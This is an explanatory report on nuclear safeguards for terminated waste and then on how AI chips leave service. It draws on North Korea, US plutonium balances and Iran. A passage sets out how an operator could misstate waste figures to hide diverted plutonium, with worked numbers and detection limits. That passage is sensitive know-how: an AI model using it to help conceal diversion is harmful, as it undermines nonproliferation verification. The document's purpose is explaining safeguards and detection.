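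Rosenthal and colleagues devote chapters to the major disputes but not to waste, so the delegations probably narrowed the article without a long argument. The practical case for narrowing it is that a repository may receive drums every week. Under the Secretariat's draft, the state would have had to report each shipment six months ahead, even for lightly contaminated rubbish containing a trace of natural uranium.

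### What an entry might contain

The table below gives two entries for an imaginary state. They are based on the article's wording and do not reproduce an official form.

| | Change of location | Planned processing |
|---|---|---|
| Waste | 48 canisters of high-level waste in glass | 30 drums of intermediate-level sludge in cement |
| Nuclear material | Plutonium | Plutonium |
| Safeguards ended | March 2021 | October 2015 |
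| Location | From Store 2 at the Northfield reprocessing site to Hall B at the Eastmoor waste store | Building 14 at the Northfield site |
| Event | Transfer on 7–18 June 2027 | Dissolution in acid and separation of americium, from 1 March 2028 |
| Report due | 15 May 2028 | 3 September 2027 |

The article does not expressly require the number of containers or the date safeguards ended, but without these details the IAEA would struggle to match an entry to its own record of the termination.

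The two entries also omit the mass of plutonium, because the article does not expressly require it. The IAEA can calculate it from the termination file. If that file gives 15 grams of plutonium per canister, the 48 canisters contain 720 grams, or 9 percent of a significant quantity. If the file is unclear, Article 2.c allows the agency to request "amplifications or clarifications" of what the state has provided, to the extent they are relevant to safeguards.

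The planned processing would get more attention. The state wants only the americium, but the solution would also contain the plutonium, so the two sides would have to agree before March 2028 on how to measure the plutonium and bring it back under safeguards.

### Access to the declared locations

Once a state identifies a waste location under this article, Article 5.a requires it to give inspectors access. A state that cannot provide access to some other places, such as laboratories that do nuclear research without nuclear material, may try to satisfy the IAEA by other means, but Article 5.a offers no such alternative for waste. The state may still ask for managed access, which means arrangements to protect safety, physical security, commercial secrets or information that could help others make weapons. These arrangements must not prevent the IAEA from doing what is needed to provide credible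 assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and what the inspectors will do. If the waste is on the site of a nuclear plant and inspectors are going there anyway, the notice can be two hours or, in exceptional cases, less. The state may send its own people with the inspectors, as long as this doesn't delay them.

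At the imaginary Eastmoor store, inspectors could count the 48 canisters, take radiation readings, collect samples and examine records of the material's origin and quantity. The list of permitted activities for a declared waste location does not include applying seals, although the list for places on a nuclear site does. If Eastmoor is a separate site with no nuclear plant, the list alone would not allow inspectors to seal the hall when they left. Any additional measure would need the agreement of the Board of Governors and consultation with the state.

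The negotiators argued at length over when inspectors could use such rights. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA must draw a conclusion about every material balance area, usually once a year. Rosenthal and colleagues report that some states, perhaps most, thought it sometimes did this too mechanically. Japan, Egypt and Brazil wanted to limit the new access to cases where a question or inconsistency had arisen. Brazil had earlier proposed that the inconsistency also be "significant". Australia, supported by Greece, Sweden, New Zealand and Denmark, replied that inspectors also needed access to confirm that a state's declared programme was consistent with its nuclear material and its capacity to produce more. Other delegations feared that tight restrictions would defeat the purpose of the reform, since Iraq had hidden part of its programme at places that already held nuclear material.

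The final text is a compromise. The IAEA may visit declared waste locations "on a selective basis" to make sure that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. It doesn't need a question or inconsistency to resolve, as it does for places such as research laboratories and equipment factories. However, Article 4 forbids it to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically".

The protocol doesn't define "selective" as a number of visits. Germany had suggested random sampling as an example of what the word could mean. If a state had declared 20 waste stores, the IAEA could visit three one year because they had received large transfers, and two others, chosen at random, the next year. A standing plan to check every store each year would probably count as the systematic verification that Article 4 forbids.

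All of this applies only if the state has identified the location. If a state moves waste to an unlisted building away from its nuclear sites, the IAEA can ask to take environmental samples there, such as swabs that might pick up traces of plutonium. Inspectors may look around the building and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question. A state that cannot grant access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

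### What the article leaves out

Low-level waste is the largest omission by volume. The main reason to accept this omission is that the plutonium is spread so thinly that recovering a useful amount would be expensive and hard to hide. The economic test is based on the same reasoning.

The cut-off works less well for highly enriched uranium, because waste is classed by its radioactivity rather than its usefulness in a weapon. This uranium gives off far less radiation per gram than plutonium, so waste can contain much more of it and still be low-level. The limits on terminating safeguards should reduce the problem, since concentrated waste would not qualify for termination.

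The other reason for the gaps is the burden that fuller reporting would impose. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* describes the protocol as a balance between more effective safeguards and avoiding "undue interference" with legitimate nuclear work. For that reason, its declarations are general, and the IAEA may not check them one by one. A requirement to remeasure old waste would be especially intrusive because workers would have to handle or open highly radioactive packages to measure material that the IAEA had already judged not worth recovering.

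Other parts of the protocol fill some of the gaps. A state must describe the research it funds, authorises or controls on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the work involves no nuclear material. It must also make every reasonable effort to report private research on processing the kinds of waste that the article covers. The declaration must include the state's approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, so an official project to recover plutonium from waste should appear there well before the 180-day notice.

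A state that wanted to recover plutonium secretly would report none of this, but the article makes its breach easier to establish. If inspectors found workers extracting plutonium from old waste and the state had not notified the IAEA, the agency could show that the state had broken its protocol without first proving that it wanted a weapon.

The lack of quantities is harder to make up for. A state must report the amount of any nuclear material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, but once safeguards on waste have been terminated, the agency depends largely on the figure it accepted at that time. If the operator got that figure wrong, by accident or on purpose, the state does not have to correct it in any later declaration under this article.

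## How misstated waste can hide missing nuclear material

The plutonium figure in a termination request comes from the plant operator, and a dishonest operator could overstate or understate it. An overstated figure can hide the fact that somebody has taken plutonium from the process. If the figure is too low, the waste contains unrecorded plutonium that the state could retrieve later. The IAEA warns plant designers about both possibilities in its 2025 waste guidance.

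### Overstated waste

An imaginary plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and loses 0.5 percent of it to waste. This loss rate is plausible, since the standard reprocessing method normally recovers more than 99 percent. In a year when its records are honest, the plant ships 7,960 kg as product and records 40 kg as waste, or five significant quantities.

Suppose someone removes 4 kg from the process, and the plant ships only 7,956 kg. If the operator records the waste correctly, the books are 4 kg short. If the operator overstates the waste by 10 percent and records 44 kg, the books balance, because 8,000 − 7,956 − 44 = 0. After two years of this, 8 kg is missing, which is one significant quantity.

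Measuring the fuel and the product more accurately would not expose the theft, because both figures are true. The waste entry is the only false number in the accounts, so inspectors have to check the waste itself.

Inspectors have even less evidence if the operator never measures the waste. Some accounts could calculate waste as the input minus the product. The gap is then zero every year, wherever the plutonium went.

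### Understated waste

In the IAEA's example of understatement, a plant can extract 99.99 percent of its nuclear material. The operator deliberately runs it less efficiently, so more material goes into the waste, and then records too little waste. At this point all the material is still at the plant. The theft happens later, when the state recovers the excess.

This version is harder to hide in the accounts. If the imaginary plant puts 44 kg into waste but records 40 kg, it still ships only 7,956 kg of product, so the accounts are 4 kg short. To close the gap, the operator has to falsify a second figure, for example by recording 4 kg less plutonium in the incoming fuel.

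| Plutonium in one year (kg) | Honest accounts | Overstated waste | Understated waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually received | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Recorded as received | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,996 |
| Shipped as product | 7,960 | 7,956 | 7,956 |
| Actually in waste | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| Recorded as waste | 40 | 44 | 40 |
| Secretly removed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gap in the books | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The operator might omit the second false figure. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 percent for reprocessing, so one standard deviation on 8,000 kg is 80 kg. A gap of 4 kg is a twentieth of that, so inspectors would have no statistical reason to question it.

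Understating the nuclear material in waste also makes the waste look more dilute, which helps it qualify for termination of safeguards. Overstating the material makes the waste look more concentrated, so an operator who overstates must keep the recorded concentration from exceeding the limit for termination.

### What inspectors can catch, and when

Suppose the 40 kg of waste plutonium is spread over 4,000 drums at 10 grams each. An operator who wants to record 44 kg could add 400 drums that contain no plutonium and declare 10 grams for each. If inspectors measured 50 of the 4,400 drums at random, they would have a better than 99 percent chance of picking at least one drum with no plutonium. The IAEA calls this kind of falsification a gross defect, because all or most of the declared material is missing from the item.

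The operator could instead write down 11 grams for every drum. Every record in the sample would be false, but to detect this, inspectors would need instruments that can reliably distinguish 10 grams from 11. This is a bias defect, in which only a small fraction of the declared material is missing. Measuring more drums averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct an instrument that always reads 10 percent high.

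Waste is hard to measure this precisely. According to the IAEA, measurements can be very uncertain because the concentrations are low, the volumes are large and the material is unevenly mixed. If inspectors could measure the plant's total waste only to within 25 percent, the uncertainty on 40 kg would be 10 kg, more than twice the false 4 kg. With a 5 percent margin, the uncertainty would fall to 2 kg, and inspectors could begin to detect the overstatement.

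Indirect methods can carry one error through a whole year's output. If a plant estimates the plutonium in its glass from a sample of the feed tank, and the sample overstates the ratio of plutonium to curium by 10 percent, the plant will overstate the plutonium in every canister by 10 percent. The IAEA therefore suggests evaluating the sampling system jointly with the state and the operator, including whether samples can evaporate and whether anyone could tamper with them. It also recommends calibrating the tanks that hold liquid waste, monitoring the shielded rooms where staff process nuclear material, and giving inspectors access to operating data. Operating data matters most for understated waste, because it should show that extraction has become less efficient before the waste reaches a drum.

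All of these checks need to happen before safeguards end. Until then, inspectors who doubt a figure can ask for another measurement. The IAEA warns that false waste figures matter especially when safeguards may be terminated, because it won't be able to verify the material afterwards. Inspectors who later visited the waste under an Additional Protocol would be comparing their readings with old records, and the plutonium might by then be sealed in glass or cement.

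The two kinds of misstatement also leave different evidence. If someone could remeasure overstated waste years later, they would find less plutonium than recorded, and the missing material would already be elsewhere, perhaps in a weapon. If they remeasured understated waste, they would find more than recorded, and the excess could still be put back under safeguards if the state had not yet recovered it.

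### North Korea's mismatched waste

In 1992, inspectors in North Korea used waste as evidence of undeclared plutonium. When a plant separates plutonium from used fuel, the proportions of isotopes in both the plutonium and the waste depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor and when it came out. Plutonium and waste from the same batch should therefore match.

North Korea gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material in May 1992, a month after its safeguards agreement took effect. The inventory included a small quantity of plutonium. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Nyongbyon, its main nuclear center. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste at Nyongbyon's reprocessing plant, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

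Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, explained the results to the UN Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA, 1993). The composition of the waste indicated that some undeclared plutonium should exist, and the composition of the plutonium indicated that there should be waste that inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the declared plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more gloves somewhere. The analyses also suggested several reprocessing campaigns, although North Korea insisted there had been only one.

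The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. Blix said it could be grams or kilograms. A sample gives the proportions of different isotopes, but inspectors also need to know the amount of waste to calculate a total, so they had to find the rest of the waste.

Blix thought this was feasible because waste is much harder to conceal than plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, one significant quantity would leave 1,600 cubic metres, enough to fill about two dozen forty-foot shipping containers.

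The agency already had two places in mind. Two IAEA officials had visited the first, a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, in September 1992. Their hosts said it had one storey, and the officials saw some military equipment but nothing nuclear. Satellite pictures taken during construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Its layout strongly suggested nuclear waste disposal. The second place looked like a waste store and closely resembled one the agency knew near Baghdad. Pictures from the autumn of 1992 showed that it was being covered with earth, that the road to it had been erased and that trees and shrubs had been planted. Blix said only that the pictures came from a third party, but an account published by the United Nations identifies the United States as the source.

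North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples at either site. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records North Korea's objections that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. The agency replied that calling a site military could not exempt it when IAEA samples had already cast doubt on the inventory. On 9 February 1993 the agency formally requested a special inspection, which it had never before used for an undeclared site. A month later North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

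On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It based the finding on the refusal of access and did not accuse North Korea of making bombs, but added that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. An innocent explanation was still possible in principle. Blix told the Security Council that states often make mistakes in these reports, and that North Korea had cleared up some minor ones. But poor measurement, such as a badly calibrated scale, is an unconvincing explanation for the larger mismatch, because the disagreement was about how many times the plant had run and the composition of what it had produced. The disguised sites also suggested concealment.

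The dispute continued without the samples. In March 1994, according to the IAEA, North Korea blocked some of the agreed inspection work at the reprocessing plant. That May, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the way North Korea was unloading the reactor's fuel would soon destroy another source of evidence. Inspectors wanted to set aside selected fuel rods and measure them to reconstruct the reactor's history, including how much plutonium it had made.

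Relations worsened until former US president Jimmy Carter travelled to North Korea in 1994, according to a former IAEA official's recollections published by PNNL, a US national laboratory. Negotiations with the United States then led to the Agreed Framework, a political deal on the nuclear programme. As far as is publicly known, inspectors have never sampled the two suspected waste sites, and nobody outside North Korea has verified whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

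### The American plutonium balances

The United States has published a much larger discrepancy in its own records. In 1996 the Department of Energy released a balance of all the plutonium the government had made or acquired since 1944, and in 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, updated it.

| Tonnes of plutonium | September 1994 | September 2009 |
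|---|---|---|
| Produced and acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| Discarded to waste | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| Other removals, such as nuclear tests | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Remaining inventory | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Waste plutonium in the separate waste accounts | 3.9 | 9.7 |

"Inventory difference" is the American term for material unaccounted for. The 2.8 tonnes in the first balance equals 350 significant quantities.

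The final row comes from a separate set of accounts. The safeguards accounts recorded plutonium as it left the inventory, while other accounts tracked it as waste for environmental and safety reasons. The U.S. Department of Energy explained in an appendix to the 1996 balance that nobody had needed to reconcile the two. They differed by 0.5 tonnes. About 0.1 tonnes was waste from outside the department, from the Navy and commercial plants, and the other 0.4 tonnes was at Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington state. A 1974 estimate there had found more plutonium in the waste than the safeguards accounts had written off. The site's records do not show whether it had counted some material twice or had sent plutonium to waste without recording it. In the second case, the unrecorded plutonium had probably become part of the inventory difference.

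The waste total more than doubled between the two balances, mostly because of new discards rather than corrections to old figures. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944-2009* (2012), new discards made up 4.4 of the 5.8 added tonnes. Most were residues that plants had once kept for recovery and the department now classed as waste. A further 0.1 tonnes came from a commercial burial site that the first balance had left out. The main corrections were 0.8 tonnes for waste from Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, and 0.4 tonnes for the high-level waste tanks at Hanford.

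Rocky Flats understated the plutonium in its waste for years. Between 1954 and 1970 it recorded 332.5 kg in waste that it later sent to Idaho for burial. A joint study by the two sites in 1995 raised the figure to 1,101.2 kg. The difference of 768.7 kg is about 96 significant quantities. For 1966 alone, the estimate rose from 31.9 kg to 153.2 kg.

The National Nuclear Security Administration mainly blames the instruments of the 1950s and 1960s, which could not measure the contents of waste containers well. It expects that correcting the waste figures will explain about 0.8 of the 0.9 tonnes still unaccounted for at Rocky Flats. The 2012 balance did not yet include this correction, which would have lowered the national inventory difference from 2.4 tonnes to about 1.6 tonnes.

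Here the operator understated the waste, apparently with no plan to recover the plutonium. It recorded too little plutonium in the waste, the shortfall appeared as an inventory difference, and later study placed most of the missing material in the burial ground. The explanation is persuasive, but the new waste figures are estimates based partly on information from Rocky Flats, and nobody dug up and measured every container.

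### Evidence of error and evidence of theft

The size of a gap in the accounts doesn't show whether measurement error or theft caused it, so investigators have to use other evidence. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Energy's 1996 balance, lists ordinary causes such as plutonium stuck in equipment, unmeasured spills, uncertain waste figures and clerical errors. About 68 percent of the inventory difference arose before the late 1960s, when the department had less accurate ways to measure plutonium and to predict how much its reactors would make. The sites that processed the most plutonium also had the largest differences, which is what measurement error would produce.

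The department accepted that theft might explain a small difference, so its staff compared the differences with security incidents and looked for signs that employees had stolen material. Where they found no breach, they considered theft less likely. This is reasonable, but a careful insider might leave no evidence, and theft would be easiest to hide among the errors at the busiest plants.

Rocky Flats understated the plutonium in its waste in 15 of the 17 years, but overstated it by 13.1 kg in 1967 and by 42.6 kg in 1968. Someone hiding plutonium in waste for later recovery would have no obvious reason to overstate it. On its own, though, an overstatement of 42.6 kg could cover a theft of more than five significant quantities. The yearly figures cannot rule out such a theft, although the early waste measurements were poor enough to explain errors in both directions.

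The most useful evidence for explaining a shortage is a matching surplus elsewhere. Cleanup crews found 0.4 tonnes of missing plutonium while emptying and closing plants at Rocky Flats and Hanford, which cut the national difference from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes. A recovery like this explains a shortage much better than a general appeal to measurement error, because someone can weigh the recovered material.

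Disagreements between accounts can last for years, as at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. *Watchdogs* (2004), an article on Military.com, quotes a letter from campaign groups to the laboratory's director. The groups had found a 1996 official memorandum in which the Department of Energy put the laboratory's plutonium waste at 610 kg and the laboratory put it at 1,375 kg. They calculated that the 765 kg difference was enough for 150 weapons, and complained that the laboratory had never explained it.

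The two figures may differ because one or both estimates were wrong or because they covered different things, so the gap doesn't show that any plutonium went missing. The department's 1996 appendix gives two reasons why its databases disagreed. Some covered only plutonium-239 while others covered every isotope, and some included waste still in the safeguarded inventory. The first reason could explain only a small part of the gap if the plutonium in the waste was mostly weapons-grade, which is less than 7 percent plutonium-240. The 2012 balance kept the figure of 610 kg for 1994 and did not discuss the higher one.

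*Plutonium Wastes from the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (Alvarez, 2010) gives a preliminary national estimate of 12.7 tonnes of plutonium in waste, 3 tonnes more than the government reported two years later for the same period. The Institute for Policy Studies, where Alvarez worked, notes that gaps in the first 25 years of records make plutonium production uncertain too. If the reactors made more plutonium than the records show, some of the extra plutonium in waste would never have appeared as missing.

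The US National Nuclear Security Administration warns that its waste estimates have "a wide margin of uncertainty" and will change as cleanup continues. No public evidence links the inventory difference to theft, but more than a tonne of it still has no confirmed explanation.

### Iran's uranium shortfall

When Iran transferred uranium from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran to its Uranium Conversion Facility, the IAEA verified less on arrival than Iran had declared. Inspectors found the shortage because the move led to a second measurement, which buried waste seldom gets. The published analyses do not describe the uranium as waste, so the case is only a comparison.

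Iran's first answers did not address the IAEA's questions, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, and Iran later supplied more information for the agency to review. After many rounds of checks, Iran admitted and corrected a mistake in its declaration, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024).

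The correction moved the shortfall from one facility's accounts to another's but did not locate the uranium. Suppose a laboratory has 100 kg on its books and reports sending all of it to another plant, where inspectors find only 95 kg. If the state changes the reported shipment to 95 kg, the receiving plant's accounts balance, but the laboratory's accounts are now 5 kg short.

The amounts in this example are invented, but something similar seems to have happened in Iran. By May 2024, the Institute for Science and International Security had reported that the correction led to a second discrepancy, at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. The IAEA had concluded that errors in accounting measurements could not explain it. That ruled out the usual innocent cause but did not show where the uranium had gone or whether anyone had diverted it.

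The institute, a US research group that is often critical of Iran, asked whether the shortage was connected to earlier work on nuclear weapons. The laboratory had once made discs of natural uranium metal. The IAEA assessed in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) that in 2003 Iranian workers drilled at least one of ten such discs at Lavisan-Shian, an undeclared site, and chemically processed the flakes. The ten discs weighed about 10 kg, and a significant quantity of natural uranium is 10,000 kg, so the discs mattered as evidence of secret work rather than as a supply of material.

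Inspectors searched for the disc among the laboratory's declared stock in 2020 and again in 2021 but could not identify it. The IAEA could not rule out that Iran had melted and recast it, which would have made it part of the declared inventory. The agency told Iran in 2022 that it had no more questions about Lavisan-Shian at that stage, although it still did not know where the disc was.

Iran rejected the allegation in its note on the 2022 report, which Iran Watch's *Explanatory Note* reproduces. Iran called the evidence fabricated and said it had made uranium metal only at the laboratory, where the IAEA had verified the material many times since 2003. Repeated verification makes a large undetected loss less likely, but it does not explain the second discrepancy, which the agency found at the same laboratory.

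The gap at the laboratory was still unresolved in May 2024. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran kept inspectors out of those sites, and the IAEA called its check of the country's enriched uranium "long overdue", according to The Algemeiner's *Checking Iran's Enriched Uranium Stock Is 'Long Overdue,' IAEA Report Says*.

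## How AI chips leave service and how long they stay useful

An AI chip leaves a data center because it has failed or because its owner wants the space, power or money for something else. Chips in the second group usually still work. A chip register that removed both groups as "retired" would mix failed chips with chips that another company could switch on within days. How much this matters depends on how many chips fail and how long the others remain worth running.

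### What happens when a chip fails

Nvidia's AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units) that operators install in servers. An H100 server may hold eight, along with ordinary processors, memory, network switches and cables. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google handles a problem that monitoring software finds in such a server. Google takes the whole server offline and runs stress tests that last many hours. If the server fails, software identifies the likely faulty part from more than 100 replaceable ones, and a technician carries out the first step of a repair plan. For a faulty processor, the technician first reseats it (takes it out and plugs it back in), then replaces it if the fault remains, and then replaces the motherboard. The tests run again after each step. A single reseat fixes many faults, and specialists take over those that persist.

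A chip that a technician has replaced is not necessarily broken. Wen and colleagues report that technicians sometimes record the wrong action, and that when they reseat several parts at once, it is hard to tell afterwards which one was faulty. Technicians will therefore class some working chips as failed without intending to deceive anyone.

The maintenance ticket is the first record of a failure. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Each ticket gives the affected GPU, the type of fault, the time it occurred and, when available, the time the ticket closed, but not what happened to the chip afterward. Only 41 percent of the tickets concerned hardware, while 46 percent concerned software and 13 percent the building or its environment, so counting every ticket as a lost chip would greatly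 overstate the losses.

An operator that can't fix a chip may send it to the maker or a service firm, and this can be slow. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that outside servicing of chips was the main limit on how quickly servers returned to service on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators that ran from March to August 2025. A chip sent for servicing is out of the building, but its owner expects to get it, or a replacement, back.

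### The exits and their records

The records in this table are typical of ordinary asset management. Companies differ in how much they keep, and most of it stays private.

| Exit | Who holds the chip afterwards | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Repair on site | The same operator | Maintenance ticket |
| Return to the maker | The maker or its service firm | Return form with serial number and fault; shipping papers |
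| Transfer to lighter work | The same operator, perhaps at another site | Internal transfer note |
| Storage | The operator or a warehouse firm | Asset list with a new location |
| Resale | A reseller, then the buyer | Invoice and shipping papers |
| Dismantling for parts | A refurbisher or parts dealer | List of the parts recovered |
| Recycling | A recycler | Receipt, by serial number or only by weight |
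| Shredding | A contractor, or the operator | Destruction certificate |

Several of these exits are hard to track in a register even when everyone reports honestly. A maker often replaces a failed chip with a different one, so the register's keeper has to retire one serial number and add another. Dismantling can separate the processor from the board that carries its label. A recycler's receipt for two tonnes of circuit boards does not identify individual chips.

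According to Compute Law Blog, a US operator retiring AI chips must wipe stored data, obey electronic-waste rules and comply with export controls. The operator could probably meet all three requirements by wiping a server and selling it to another US company, leaving no public record of the new owner.

### Interrupted jobs and dead chips

The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days on as many as 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed 58.7 percent of the unexpected ones to GPU problems. The chips in such a job must stay synchronized, so one fault can stop all of them. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

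Lockwood reproduces Meta's breakdown, which has 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from the fast memory (HBM3) packaged with them. If every one of those 220 events had killed a chip, the annual loss would be

*220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9 percent*

Compute Law Blog cites a failure rate of about 9 percent a year implied by Meta's study, presumably based on the study's count of interruptions. That count can exceed the number of chips that failed permanently, because a GPU that stops a job may run again after a reset, and one bad chip can stop a job several times.

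Newer studies make the same distinction necessary. The table converts their counts into events per 100 chips per year.

| Cluster | What the operator or researchers counted | Events per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: 16,384 H100s, 54 days | All unexpected interruptions | 17 |
| Llama 3 | Faulty GPU or its HBM3 memory | 9 |
| Later Meta job: about 32,000 GPUs | All unexpected interruptions | 10 |
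| Later Meta job | Faulty GPU computing or HBM3 memory | 3 |
| Korean cluster: 504 B200s, 55 days | All failure events | 22 |
| Delta: 848 A40s and A100s, 855 days | Chips with severe memory faults | 0.3 to 0.7 |

The later Meta figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The conversion assumes eight chips per server. Faulty GPU computing had fallen from the top cause of interruptions to the fourth, partly because Meta had become quicker to isolate malfunctioning GPUs. Isolating a GPU protects the job but doesn't show that the chip is dead. Interruptions can also cluster on a few machines, and Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers.

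The Korean cluster had 17 failure events, a small sample. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains the remedy for each error code the GPUs reported. A GPU that had "fallen off the bus", meaning the server could no longer reach it, needed a server reboot. Errors in the links between GPUs needed a GPU reset, and a contained memory error needed only a job restart. Operators also kept servers that had slowed down or looked suspicious out of large jobs, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions. Lablup warns that exclusions do not correspond one-to-one with hardware defects.

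Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, has the widest gap between errors and dead chips. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted 63,253 GPU errors there in 855 days. More than half were memory errors that the hardware had failed to contain, and a single GPU produced 99 percent of those. Three kinds of severe memory fault affected six, four and four GPUs, for a total of between six and 14, depending on how much the groups overlap. Cui and colleagues say that staff "likely replaced" the chips in two of the groups. Most of these faults appeared while Delta was still in testing. The total works out to under 1 percent of Delta's GPUs a year, which is closer to a minimum than to an average because it leaves out any chips that staff replaced for other reasons.

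Some published rates are much higher, but it is often unclear what they measure. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures needing vendor repair. That would be at least 24 percent a year, but the summary doesn't specify whether this is a percentage of chips, servers or something else.

Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, shows how a lifetime figure can mislead. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts an average of 2.8 years before failure at Titan into a loss of about 30 percent a year. At that rate, roughly nine in ten chips would have failed within seven years. But in the cleaned Titan data that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses, only 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs (22 percent) had at least one failure of the two main kinds. The 2.8-year average may cover mainly the chips that failed. The 22 percent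 isn't a full lifetime rate either, because researchers did not observe every chip for the whole period.

Warranty claims are a closer measure of actual replacement. Club386's *Nvidia GPU warranty claims rise sharply, costing the company $894M in 2025* puts the share of cards needing repair or replacement below 1 percent, although this covers gaming cards as well as data-center chips. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an anonymous estimate, puts permanent failures of chips like the H100 and A100 at 2.5 to 6 percent a year, with a central value of 4 percent. Meta's 148 faulty-GPU interruptions would imply a rate at the top of that range if each had been a separate dead chip.

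A reasonable guess is that a few percent of AI chips fail permanently each year under heavy use, but no public study tracks permanent failures in a large fleet of current chips. A company with 100,000 chips could write off anywhere from several hundred to 9,000 in a year and cite a published figure to support it.

### How long companies expect chips to last

Companies depreciate servers, meaning they spread the cost over an estimated useful life. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to expenses if its estimated life is six years, or $10,000 a year if it is three, so a longer estimate raises reported profits in the early years.

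In the first half of the 2020s, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all lengthened the official life of their servers from three or four years to six, according to theCUBE Research. Oracle later moved from five years to six at the start of its 2025 fiscal year, according to Behind the Balance Sheet, and Hudson Labs lists the same change at DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon cut the life of some servers and networking equipment from six years back to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It also recorded $920 million of extra depreciation for equipment it was retiring early. Meta has gone up to seven years, but only for some servers it does not use for AI, according to CTech.

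Fortune (2026) reports depreciation periods of roughly five or six years at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. It also quotes a critic, Brightman, who argues that the chips' real lives are much shorter. He considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running cost and cost of capital. SiliconANGLE (2025), in an analysis that theCUBE Research also published, calls a life of two or three years incorrect. It expects companies to settle on about five years, because chips bought for training can move to inference, which means running finished models for users.

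The two sides are partly answering different questions. Brightman's test measures whether buying the chip was a good investment. An owner who has already paid for the chip will keep running it as long as it earns more than it costs in electricity, maintenance and space. A later buyer who pays a fifth of the original price has much less to recover. Chips can therefore fail Brightman's test and stay in use for years, and a book value of zero is not evidence that a chip has stopped working.

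Together with fleet growth, useful life also determines how many chips retire each year. If a company doubles its purchases every year and retires chips after six years, the chips it retires in any year equal less than 1 percent of its fleet, because it bought so few six years earlier. If it retires them after three years, the figure is about 7 percent. When growth slows, retirements rise as a share of the fleet. The large numbers of chips bought today will leave service in the early 2030s on a six-year schedule, or before the end of the decade on a three-year one.

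### The lawful secondhand market

In October 2026, a reseller in Minnesota listed a complete decommissioned computing cluster on eBay for $59.7 million. It had 300 racks with 9,600 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* called the price reasonable. Clubic's *NVIDIA : un supercalculateur géant avec 9 600 GPU A100* reports that the racks came from a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies, which had probably moved to newer hardware. The seller withdrew the listing on 28 October because the equipment was no longer available, according to menow.fr's *9 600 puces Nvidia sur eBay pour 59,7 millions de dollars*. Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* notes that nobody confirmed a sale, and no buyer or sale price is public. There is no sign of anything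 improper, but public sources don't show what happened to the chips after the listing was withdrawn.

Compute Exchange, a marketplace that previously dealt in reserved computing time, opened a service for used and refurbished GPUs in July 2026. The company says that demand is concentrated on H100s and A100s, that buyers include AI startups, cloud providers and other businesses, and that requests range from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs (Compute Exchange, 2026). These requests may not lead to sales, and the company has an interest in making the market look busy. It also offers independent tests of a used chip's condition, which suggests that buyers expect these chips to keep working.

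The prices below are mostly asking prices or come from firms that trade in the hardware.

| Chip and condition | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A100 40 GB, new | $10,000–12,000 | Laurent |
| A100 40 GB, refurbished | About $7,800 | Laurent |
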